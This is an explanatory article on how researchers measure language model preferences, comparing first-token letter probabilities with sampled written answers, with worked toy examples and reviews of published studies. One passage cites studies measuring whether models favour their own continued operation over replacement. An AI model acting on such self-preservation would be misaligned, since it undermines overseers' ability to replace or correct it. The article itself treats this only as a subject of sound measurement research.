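# Token probabilities and sampled text as measures of language model preferences

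## How a language model answers a forced-choice question

A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of the listed options, usually by letter. Experimental economists used the format with people for decades before researchers applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use the answers to report what political opinions a model expresses, how it ranks values, or whether it favours its own continued operation. In this work, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it tends to choose that outcome, which doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

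To answer a forced-choice question, a language model computes a probability for every token (piece of text) that could come next, and a separate procedure uses those probabilities to produce a written reply. A researcher can compare the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply (the first-token readout), or let the model write and then classify which option the reply chooses (the text readout). The two readouts give different answers on some questions, and the text readout also depends on how the text is generated and how many replies the researcher collects.

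Suppose a model receives this question: "Which would you prefer? A: You receive a kayak. B: You receive a horse. Respond with only A or B." Both outcomes are from the list that *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used to study whether models' choices fit a consistent ranking. The numbers below are invented, but a real model goes through the same steps.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

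A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, single letters or symbols. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. The question about the kayak and the horse enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which the network turns into a list of numbers, h, for the last position in the prompt. Each position can draw on all the earlier ones, so h reflects the whole question.

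The model then scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. For token i the score is

z(i) = w(i) · h + b(i)

where w(i) is a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training and b(i) is a learned constant. The score is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

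p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a number the user can often set.

Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, "A", "B", "Sure" and "As". The last two are included because models sometimes disobey the instruction to give only a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) mentions "Sure" as a conversational opening, and *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "As an AI model I cannot". Let the logits be 2.0 for "A", 1.6 for "B", 2.2 for "Sure" and 0 for "As". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.95, 9.03 and 1.00, which sum to 22.37. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities in the middle row of this table. The other rows use the same logits at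 other temperatures.

| Temperature | "A" | "B" | "Sure" | "As" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.504 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 0.403 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.336 | 0.112 |

A lower temperature concentrates probability on the top token and a higher one spreads it out, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. In the ratio p(A)/p(B), the softmax denominator cancels, leaving exp((z(A) − z(B))/T). The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is therefore the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature. Here it is 0.4 at temperature 1, 0.8 at temperature 0.5 and 0.2 at temperature 2. The logits of "Sure" and "As" don't affect it.

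### Greedy decoding and sampling

A piece of software called the decoder then takes the probabilities and returns one token.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "Sure". Researchers usually ask for greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0, although the softmax is undefined there because it would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software normally treats this setting as a special case, taking the top token directly and breaking ties by a fixed rule.

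Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. One way is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "A" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.330, "B" the stretch from there to 0.552, "Sure" the stretch from there to 0.955, and "As" the rest. The decoder generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.21 gives "A", and a draw of 0.70 gives "Sure".

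Many systems shorten the list of tokens before sampling from it. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps the most probable tokens, taking only as many as it needs for their probabilities to reach a total of p. It then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, the toy decoder would keep "Sure", "A" and "B" and discard "As", so the reply that declines to choose would never appear, however many replies the researcher collected.

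The chosen token is added to the end of the prompt, and the model runs again to produce the next one. If the first token was "A", the reply can stop there. If it was "Sure", the reply might continue "Sure, I would prefer", and the model then computes new probabilities for "A" and "B" based on the longer text. These might be 0.2 for "A" and 0.8 for "B", and they need not match the probabilities at the start of the reply.

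### Four records of one answer

A researcher who asks about the kayak and the horse can record any of four results. The results below are for the toy model at temperature 1, except the one from greedy decoding.

| Record | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | Reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as first token and rescales them to sum to one | A 60%, B 40% |
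| One greedy answer | Lets the model write with greedy decoding | B |
| One sampled answer | Lets the model write once with sampling | A, if the first draw is 0.21 |
| Answer frequency | Samples many replies and counts | A 41%, B 54%, neither 4% |

The letter probabilities are calculated from 0.330 for "A" and 0.221 for "B", ignoring "Sure" and "As". Greedy decoding starts with "Sure" and goes on to "B", the more likely letter after that opening. Over many samples, "A" can be the first token, with probability 0.330, or follow "Sure", with probability 0.403 × 0.2, or 0.081, for a total of 0.411. The total for "B" is 0.221 plus 0.323, or 0.544, and the remaining 0.045 is the probability of a reply that declines to choose. The letter probabilities therefore favor the kayak by three to two, while the written answers lean towards the horse. The single sampled answer agrees with the letter probabilities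 only because of the random number that was drawn.

If the model had put all its probability on the two letters, in the same 60 to 40 proportion, the measures would mostly agree on which option it prefers, but some would still give more information than others. The greedy answer would be A, and a single sample would be B four times in ten. Only the letter probabilities and the answer frequency would show the split, and the frequency needs a fair number of samples to estimate it. For a true rate near one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with a hundred.

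Each readout also involves decisions that the table leaves out. Researchers have to sort written replies into options. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses pattern matching to extract the final letter from replies to questions about shutdown, and counts a reply without one as unparseable. For letter probabilities, researchers have to decide which tokens count, because the same answer may correspond to several, such as a capital and a lowercase letter. Some probabilities can also be unavailable. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put census questions to OpenAI's models, but the company's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so a letter outside the top five had no visible probability.

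Whether they record token probabilities or sampled text, careful researchers also swap the order of the options. They ask the question again with the horse as A and the kayak as B, then average the results for each outcome. A model that always picks A then scores 50–50, whereas with a single order it would have appeared to have a firm preference.

### What published claims rest on

Researchers use all four records. The standard example for letter probabilities is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to nine models. They took the log probability of each option letter as the next token, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described this method in 2023 as the "de-facto standard methodology" for surveying language models.

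In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, both in the abstract and in detailed dilemmas. They used greedy (deterministic) decoding throughout and had another language model classify the replies. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) left the models on default settings and asked which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, apparently sampling one answer for each of 5,000 to 50,000 different scenarios. This design measures patterns across scenarios but shows little about how consistently a model would give the same answer to any one of them. For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues collected ten replies to each prompt at temperature 1, with the options in both orders, and worked from the counts.

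A measure's name does not always show what data it comes from. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a win probability for each pair of statements from 20 trials, ten in each order, all run at temperature 0. Where that setting takes effect, all ten trials in one order give the same greedy answer, unless small numerical differences between runs on the provider's machines change it. The win probability for a pair is then almost always 0, one half or 1, although it looks like an answer frequency.

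Some papers use both token probabilities and sampled text. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate restrictions on rights from 1 to 5, and used the probabilities of the digits where a provider disclosed them. For the other models, they took ten samples at temperature 1 instead. For free-text replies, they took five samples at temperature 0.6.

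Claims that models favour their own survival often rest on sampled text. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a newer system should replace the current one. The same model played first the current system and then the newer one. They sampled at recommended settings, with five runs for downloadable models and three for most models accessed through a company's API. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) included questions on self-preservation in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They ran three repetitions for each amount of reasoning allowed, at temperature 1 for Claude and OpenAI models and 0.6 for the rest. Both studies measured rates at these particular settings, and the rates may not hold at others.

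Researchers can't always choose freely among the four records. All four are available for models with downloadable weights, because researchers can access every logit. Companies that sell access to a model can withhold the data or settings that some records require. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which rules out letter probabilities for those models. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, includes a message rejecting any temperature except 1, which rules out greedy decoding. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature and top-p settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list "always-on adaptive thinking" for Claude Fable 5.2, so users cannot switch off the reasoning before the reply. Sampled text may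 be the only record available for models with such limits, and a researcher who wants to compare one of them with the 2023 opinion surveys has to change the measurement as well as the model.

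## How letter probabilities relate to written answers

The toy model's answer frequency for the kayak was the probability that its reply began with "A" plus the probability that it began with "Sure" followed by "A". A real model's answer frequency is also a sum, but over a huge number of possible openings.

### Adding up the openings

Call whatever the model writes before its choice the opening, h. It may be a few words, such as "I would choose", or nothing at all. At temperature 1, the probability that the written reply chooses A is

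P(reply chooses A) = Σ P(h) × P(A | h)

The sum runs over every opening h, where P(h) is the probability that the reply begins with h and P(A | h) is the probability that the model chooses A immediately afterwards. The empty opening has P(h) = 1 because every reply begins with it. Repeated sampling estimates the sum without listing the openings.

The first-token readout uses only the term for the empty opening, rescaled over the two letters:

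first-token readout for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the model tends to answer in full sentences. When asked to choose between the kayak (A) and the horse (B), it starts with "I" with probability 0.90, "A" with probability 0.07 and "B" with probability 0.03. After "I", it always continues with "would choose", and it then picks B 80% of the time.

| Opening | Chooses A | Chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
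| None (the reply starts with the letter) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| "I would choose" | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| All replies | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The first token is a letter with probability 0.10, and it is the kayak's letter with probability 0.07, so the first-token readout is 70% for the kayak. The model picks the horse in 75% of its written replies. Both figures are correct, but the 70% applies only to the one reply in ten that starts with a letter.

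How far apart can the two readouts be? Let s be the total probability of the option letters as first token, f the first-token readout for A, and r the share of all other replies that choose A. The written share of A is then s × f + (1 − s) × r, and it differs from the first-token readout by

(1 − s) × (r − f)

In the example this is 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.7), or −0.45, which lowers 70% to 25%. Since r and f both lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1 − s. If the letters hold 99% of the probability, the two readouts can differ by at most one percentage point, which could still change the winner if the model is almost evenly split.

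A researcher can therefore calculate the worst-case error from s alone, without generating any text. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investment portfolios and reported s, which was as low as 0.76 for one model. At that value, a first-token readout could be off by up to 24 percentage points, but it would be exactly right if the model chose A at the same rate in replies that open with words as in replies that open with a letter.

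### Two ways the first token can mislead

The bound assumes that a reply starting with "A" has chosen that option. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that this can be false, and they distinguish this failure from the problem in the example above.

"Misalignment" here means that the model's most probable first token isn't an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". The term doesn't refer to whether an AI system shares human goals. The first-token readout still produces a number when this happens, because it compares the letters only with each other. Probabilities of 0.0007 for A and 0.0003 for B give A the same 70% share as probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers can easily detect this failure by checking the top token in the whole vocabulary or adding up the probability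 on the letters.

In "misinterpretation", the model's first token is an option letter, but the model uses it as a word. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C". Adding up the probability on the letters doesn't reveal this failure, because the article "A" and the answer "A" can be the same token and both count towards the total.

Suppose half the replies starting with "A" in the kayak example say "A horse would be more useful, so B". The first-token probabilities are unchanged, so the readout is still 70% for the kayak. But now 3.5% of all replies start with "A" and choose the kayak, while 6.5% start with "A" or "B" and choose the horse. The readout is therefore wrong even for the replies that start with one of those letters. The share of all replies choosing the kayak falls from 25% to 21.5%.

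The error favors the option labeled "A", because "A" is also an English word and "B" isn't. If the researcher swaps the order of the options, the extra probability goes to the kayak in one order and the horse in the other, so the average of the two orders moves towards 50–50. Swapping keeps the error from favoring one outcome, but it can make a firm preference look weak.

Changing the labels is one way to check for the problem. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly selected tokens and found no meaningful difference in their results. But their prompts ended with "I choose Option", after which "A" is unlikely to be an article, so their finding may not apply to prompts that end with the question.

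Researchers also have to decide what counts as starting with a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues accepted a label with up to two spaces or line breaks before it. Buchanan and Foster added the probabilities of "A" with and without a leading space when a model's vocabulary had both. They also mention that some models put formatting symbols, such as the asterisks used for bold type, before the label. A strict first-token readout counts such a reply as not starting with a letter, even though the model answers immediately.

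### The pivot token

Token probabilities can still be useful when the answer comes later in the reply. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) read them at the pivot token, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. In "I would choose B", the pivot token is "B". It can also be part of a word. When GPT-4o chose between Pampers and Huggies diapers in their experiment, the pivot token was usually "P" or "H" and appeared about six tokens into the reply on average.

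At the pivot position, Sun and Zhang take the probabilities of the options and rescale them to sum to one. They call the result "model belief", without taking a position on whether models have beliefs. For a run with opening h and two options, the belief in A is

b(A) = P(A | h) / (P(A | h) + P(B | h))

This is the formula for the first-token readout, applied after whatever opening the model wrote. The opening varies from run to run, so b(A) does too. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of b(A) over runs equals the probability that the written reply chooses A if the sampling is unbiased, meaning that the decoder draws each token in proportion to the model's own probabilities. This requires temperature 1 and the full vocabulary.

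The proof is short:

1. Take a run in which the model has written the opening h and the next token is the pivot token. By definition that token is either "A" or "B".
2. Given those two facts, the probability that it is "A" is P(A | h) divided by P(A | h) + P(B | h), which is b(A).
3. Average both sides over all runs. By the law of total expectation, averaging the probability of choosing A within each kind of run gives the overall probability of choosing A. So the average of b(A) equals the long-run answer frequency.

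In the kayak example, one run in ten has its pivot at the first token, where b(A) is 0.7. The other nine have it after "I would choose", where b(A) is 0.2. The average is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.25, which matches the answer frequency. A first-token readout gives 70% because it reflects only the runs that have their pivot at the first token.

The researcher still has to generate replies, since there is no other practical way to find out which openings the model uses and how often. But each reply yields more information. A written choice is recorded as 0 or 1, while the belief at the pivot shows how close the choice was. Sun and Zhang express the difference as

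variance of the choice = variance of b(A) + average of b(A) × (1 − b(A))

The last term can't be negative, so averages of beliefs are at least as precise as averages of choices from the same number of runs. In the example, the variance is 0.1875 for choices and 0.0225 for beliefs, so a researcher who counts written answers needs about eight times as many replies for the same precision. The advantage disappears if the opening already determines the choice, because b(A) is then always 0 or 1.

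### What breaks the equality

The most obvious problem is that temperature affects the beliefs. Sun and Zhang compute them from the model's own probabilities, which the temperature setting doesn't alter, but each belief also depends on the opening, and temperature affects which opening the decoder selects. The table shows the kayak example at different temperatures.

| Setting | Written replies choosing A | Average belief in A |
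|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, full vocabulary | 25% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5, full vocabulary | 6% | 20% |
| Temperature 2, full vocabulary | 42% | 36% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

At temperature 0.5, almost every reply opens with "I", which lowers the average belief to about 0.2. The decoder also sharpens the choice between the letters, so the model chooses A in far fewer than 20% of its written replies.

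Truncated sampling has a similar effect. With top-p at 0.8, the decoder discards both letters as first tokens and then discards "A" after "I would choose", because "B" alone accounts for 80% of the probability. Sampled answers therefore never pick the kayak, although the model assigns it a one in four chance. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 to avoid this.

A researcher with all the logits can fix both problems by applying the same temperature and cut-off to the recorded probabilities. The beliefs then average to the answer frequency at that setting, which is 6% at temperature 0.5. Such corrections do not make answer frequencies from different temperatures interchangeable.

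The proof assumes that every run reaches a pivot token, but a refusal has none. Suppose the model opens with "I can't choose" in 20% of replies and "I would choose" in 70%, with everything else as before. It now picks the kayak in 21% of all replies, the horse in 59% and neither in 20%. The average belief in the kayak, taken over the runs that have a pivot, is 26%. This matches the answer frequency only if the researcher also leaves refusals out of the text count (21 out of 80). The first-token readout remains at 70% and doesn't show that the model ever refuses.

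Finally, finding the pivot token is error-prone because replies are easy to misread. Sun and Zhang provide two methods. One is a program that scans the reply for the first word or letter that names an option, and the other is a second language model that reads the reply and returns the pivot's position. The program can be set to wait for a marker such as "Answer:" so that it doesn't stop at a passing mention. Without a marker, it would stop at "A" in "Between A and B, I'd take B". The probabilities there reflect which option the model was about to mention first rather than its choice. If a different program classifies the written answers and gets this reply right, the two measures will disagree because the scanning program misread the reply.

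### What outsiders can see

Researchers can calculate everything above for a model they have downloaded. Whether they can do so for a model that a company runs on its own servers depends on the company, the model and sometimes the settings.

According to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, users can request the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position, set the temperature from 0 to 2, change top-p, and ask for up to 128 replies at once. Support for these settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

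The top twenty tokens are usually enough at the pivot, where a few tokens tend to hold most of the probability, as Sun and Zhang note. They can be too few at the start of a reply. The 21st-ranked token can have a probability of almost 5%, and "B" had only 3% in the kayak example, so the list could include "A" but omit "B". A researcher who then treated the probability of "B" as zero would report a 100% preference for the kayak.

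OpenAI's newer models restrict access to token probabilities and sampling settings. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, users can set the temperature and get token probabilities only when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither token probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It also has no setting to turn reasoning off, whereas OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists one for the models released in July. The changelog's November entries for GPT-6.2 don't mention token probabilities or temperature.

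If a model reasons before answering, its first-token probabilities would be of little use even if the company provided them, because the first token begins the reasoning, not the answer. Using the first token after the reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice by then, and in another run it might have led to the other option.

Access to token probabilities from Google's models has depended on how users reach the models. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini through an interface designed to accept OpenAI-style requests. A reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet. However, Buchanan and Foster got first-token probabilities from Google for some of their tests in June 2026, so those tests needed only one query per question.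 For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they relied on repeated samples.

Older models that do provide probabilities are also disappearing. Samway and colleagues obtained probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo for their study of human rights, but OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on October 23, 2026. Anyone who has kept a copy of a downloadable model can still repeat the measurement.

### Mixed measurements in one table

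Because access is so uneven, some studies use token probabilities for one group of models and samples for another, then report the results side by side. For example, one table in Buchanan and Foster lists estimates of aversion to financial risk that come from logits for seven downloadable models and from sampled choices for five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Buchanan and Foster required a one-token answer, set the temperature to 1 and kept the full vocabulary. There is a good case for this design because both methods estimate the same probability if the model complies. No text comes before the letter, so there are no possible openings to sum over, and the share of samples choosing A converges on the probability that the letter readout gives directly, without sampling error.

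The rows also differ in how the models were prompted. For the downloadable models, Buchanan and Foster inserted the words "I choose Option" at the start of the model's reply. For the other models, they could only put those words at the end of the user's message, so the model could still begin its reply differently. A gap between a Qwen model and a Claude model in the table could therefore partly reflect this difference in prompts.

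The statistics for how well the estimates fit the data aren't comparable either, so the lower values for the companies' models don't necessarily mean that those models choose less consistently. The downloadable models have ordinary R² values of 0.89 to 0.98, calculated on logits that contain no sampling noise, while the companies' models have pseudo-R² values of 0.43 to 0.89, calculated on individual choices. Even if the researchers knew every choice probability exactly, they couldn't predict the outcome of each random draw, so the pseudo-R² would normally stay below 1.

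Mixing the two methods is riskier in the study by Samway and colleagues, who used ten samples where they could not get the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5. A rating with a true probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, but would always appear in the digits' probabilities. Two models with identical probabilities could therefore appear to have different distributions, and the sampled model's ratings would often look more concentrated than they are.

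## How often the two readouts disagree

In the toy example, the letter probabilities favored the kayak and the written answers favored the horse. Researchers measure how often this happens with real models by calculating the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which the most probable option letter at the first token differs from the option chosen in the written reply. In February 2024, Wang and colleagues reported tests of six chat models from 2023 and found that the rate could exceed 60%.

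### Opinion questions

Wang and colleagues used 414 questions about public issues from the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had turned into prompts. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral. Each model saw every question ten times, with the options in a different random order each time. The options included "Refused", which the first-token readout could select like any other. The models generated text with greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the mismatches.

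The researchers also varied the instructions. The loosest version told the model to choose one of the listed options. A stricter one told it to "only give a single letter", and the strictest told it to "start your answer with a single letter". A fourth version showed a sample question with placeholder options, followed by "Answer: C".

For Llama 2, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (70 billion). The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch for every model except the newer Mistral 7B, but some mismatch remained.

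The smallest Llama 2's disagreement rate of 66.2% is closer to chance than to full agreement. The sample questions in the paper have four to six options, and two readouts that each picked at random from five options would disagree 80% of the time. With two options, random picks would disagree only half the time, so the 66.2% figure doesn't carry over directly to questions like the kayak and the horse.

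Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 refused in as many as 51.4% of its replies, either by choosing "Refused" or by declining to answer, while the largest refused in fewer than 10%. Santurkar and colleagues had measured refusal rates with token probabilities and found them to be low. A researcher who only wants to know which option a model picks when it picks one could exclude refusals, but considerable mismatch remained even without them.

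The sample question, which ended with "Answer: C", unintentionally biased the largest Llama 2 towards C. C was the model's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both readouts shifted towards A and B. Because the options were shuffled, a model that almost always picks C would spread its choices across all the opinions, and a researcher could mistake this for a lack of opinion.

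### Factual questions

When questions have correct answers, the two readouts can also be compared by accuracy. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and told the models to answer with only a single letter. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on first-token probabilities. For the three Mistral models, which had mismatch rates of 9% to 15%, the two scores differed by less than one percentage point.

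The written answers didn't do better in every subject. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" category, so its written answers scored zero there, while the first-token readout recorded an answer to each question.

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) published a similar comparison for ten models in the same month. The two studies share some models, but their results are very different. The table shows mismatch rates on MMLU, which for Lyu and colleagues are 100 minus their agreement figures.

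| Model | Wang and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 15.1% (v0.1), 10.2% (v0.2) | 60.8% |

The smallest Llama 2 has the worst mismatch rate in one study and one of the best in the other, while Mistral 7B shows the reverse. The prompts probably explain part of this. Lyu and colleagues read the letter probabilities after the words "The correct answer is", where a model is unlikely to continue with an opening like "Sure". This would help Llama 2, but it doesn't explain Mistral's poor result. A mismatch rate depends on the prompt and the way replies are read, as well as on the model.

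Agreement also depended on the type of question. Across the ten models, letter probabilities matched written answers 25% to 85% of the time on MMLU, and 56% to 93% of the time on a reading comprehension test. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced agreement for all four models that Lyu and colleagues tested this way. Scoring the full text of each option instead of its letter usually reduced agreement too. For Llama 2 13B Chat on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, agreement fell from 76% to 28%.

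### Newer models

The 66.2% figure is for a small model from 2023, and no published study appears to report a mismatch rate for preference or opinion questions on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest thing to a retest is a robustness check by Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They asked models to answer Pew questions as members of various demographic groups, then compared the answer distribution implied by token probabilities with the distribution of written answers over multiple runs. This comparison doesn't give a mismatch rate, because two similar distributions can still have different top answers.

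The two readouts can disagree very rarely on factual questions when the answer format is strict. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most of them from around 2024. They asked for a single letter and started the reply with "Answer:". For 11 of the models, the written letter matched the first-token readout at least 98.5% of the time. The other two were base models, which have had no chat training, and they sometimes wrote no letter at all. Because decoding was greedy, the high agreement mainly shows that the models followed the format.

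Newer models can still answer outside the permitted options when the prompt is confusing. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question included its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and three Qwen3 models almost always started by answering that question instead. For the smallest model, the five permitted numbers had a typical combined probability of about 3 in 10^15. Rescaling these probabilities still produced a forecast, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether a reader's answer was correct.

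A preference study could have the same problem if it quoted a question and then asked the model something about that question. To catch this, Guo and colleagues recommend reading the text the model generates as well as checking its token probabilities.

Some companies withhold token probabilities, which makes retesting harder. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, compares written letters with letter probabilities. The comparison was possible for GPT-4o but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

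Researchers still use the first-token method. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) simulates answers to a values survey from the 20 most probable first tokens. If an option letter isn't among the 20, it gets an equal share of the leftover probability, capped at the probability of the least likely letter on the list. This avoids treating a missing letter as impossible, but it doesn't show whether the model would have written that letter, or any letter.

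### Which readout is more stable

One way to choose between two readouts that disagree is to see which is less affected by irrelevant changes to the question. Wang and colleagues used entropy to measure how much each model's answers to the opinion questions varied across the ten shuffled orders. Entropy is zero if the answer never changes and rises as the answers spread out. Written answers were usually more consistent than first-token answers. With the loosest instruction, the smallest Llama 2 had an entropy of 0.41 for written answers and 1.19 for first-token answers.

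Mixtral was the exception, because its first-token answers were more consistent than its written ones under all three instructions without a sample question, by 0.52 to 0.68 with the loosest wording. The older Mistral 7B scored the same on both under the two stricter instructions.

In a follow-up two months later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested four models on MMLU after adding typos, swapping letters within words, swapping words, or reordering the options. Except when testing option order, they shuffled the options five times for each altered question and took the majority answer, so that order effects wouldn't distort the results. The table gives the entropy for two of these changes.

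| Model | Mismatch rate | Typos: first token | Typos: text | Option order: first token | Option order: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.2) | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more stable than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates. For Mistral 7B, where the two mostly agreed, neither was much more stable. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". This changed up to nearly 70% of first-token answers for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, far more than it changed their written answers. For Mistral 7B, it changed about a quarter of both kinds of answer.

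Some of the instability came from reading the wrong token. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually repeats "Answer:" before giving a letter. When Wang and colleagues read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, the probabilities became slightly more stable but were still less stable than the text answers.

However, stability is weak evidence that a readout measures a preference, because a model that always refuses is perfectly stable. In the follow-up, the smallest Llama 2 showed no bias towards any option letter in "moral scenarios" because it refused all 895 questions. Refusals may also partly explain why its written answers to opinion questions were stable.

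Refusals can also make text less stable if they occur only some of the time. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why Mistral 7B had slightly higher entropy for text. The model sometimes refused in writing or wrote that no answer was correct, and the first-token readout had no such outcomes. Something similar might explain the Mixtral result, but the first study doesn't test this.

### Whether text is the right standard

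A mismatch rate treats the written answer as the model's real choice, but extracting that answer from the reply can introduce large errors. Wang and colleagues labeled 2,070 replies by hand and compared several ways of sorting them automatically. Searching for an option letter followed by a period was right 55% of the time on average, and 25% of the time for the smallest Llama 2. A language model they trained on about 1,000 labeled replies was right 99% of the time.

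A 1% sorting error rate can change the mismatch rate by at most about one percentage point, so sorting mistakes can't explain a rate of 66.2%. With simple letter matching, the error could reach 75 points for the smallest Llama 2. However, the 99% accuracy figure comes from replies by the same models that supplied the training data, so it may not hold for models with other writing styles.

Some replies have no single correct label. In one example from the study, a model was asked how other countries viewed the United States under Joe Biden and answered "C. A little more positively or D. A lot more positively". For simplicity, the researchers counted the classifier as correct if it returned either letter.

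In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and compared several automatic methods with their judgments. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Free reply | Reasoning before the answer | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
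| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Best trained extractor | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

These results support treating text as the better record of a model's answers, especially when the model can answer freely. A fixed format removes most of the difference. Molfese and colleagues also matched patterns far more accurately than Wang and colleagues did, probably because they used more patterns and different models.

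Trained extractors tend to report a choice even when the reply doesn't make one. Molfese and colleagues collected 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option but the conclusion named another, such as a reply that placed most Venus figurines in Europe and then answered "Africa". Human readers label such replies as having no valid answer, but the best extractor did so in only 1.9% of cases. The extractors also often picked an option themselves when given deliberately ambiguous replies, in one case up to 96.9% of the time. On a preference question, an extractor like this could report its own preference instead of the studied model's.

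Newer extractors may be better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that recent models, including small ones, judge whether a free-form answer matches a reference answer about as reliably as people do. But preference questions have no correct answer to use as a reference, so this result doesn't show how well the models would detect a reply that makes no choice.

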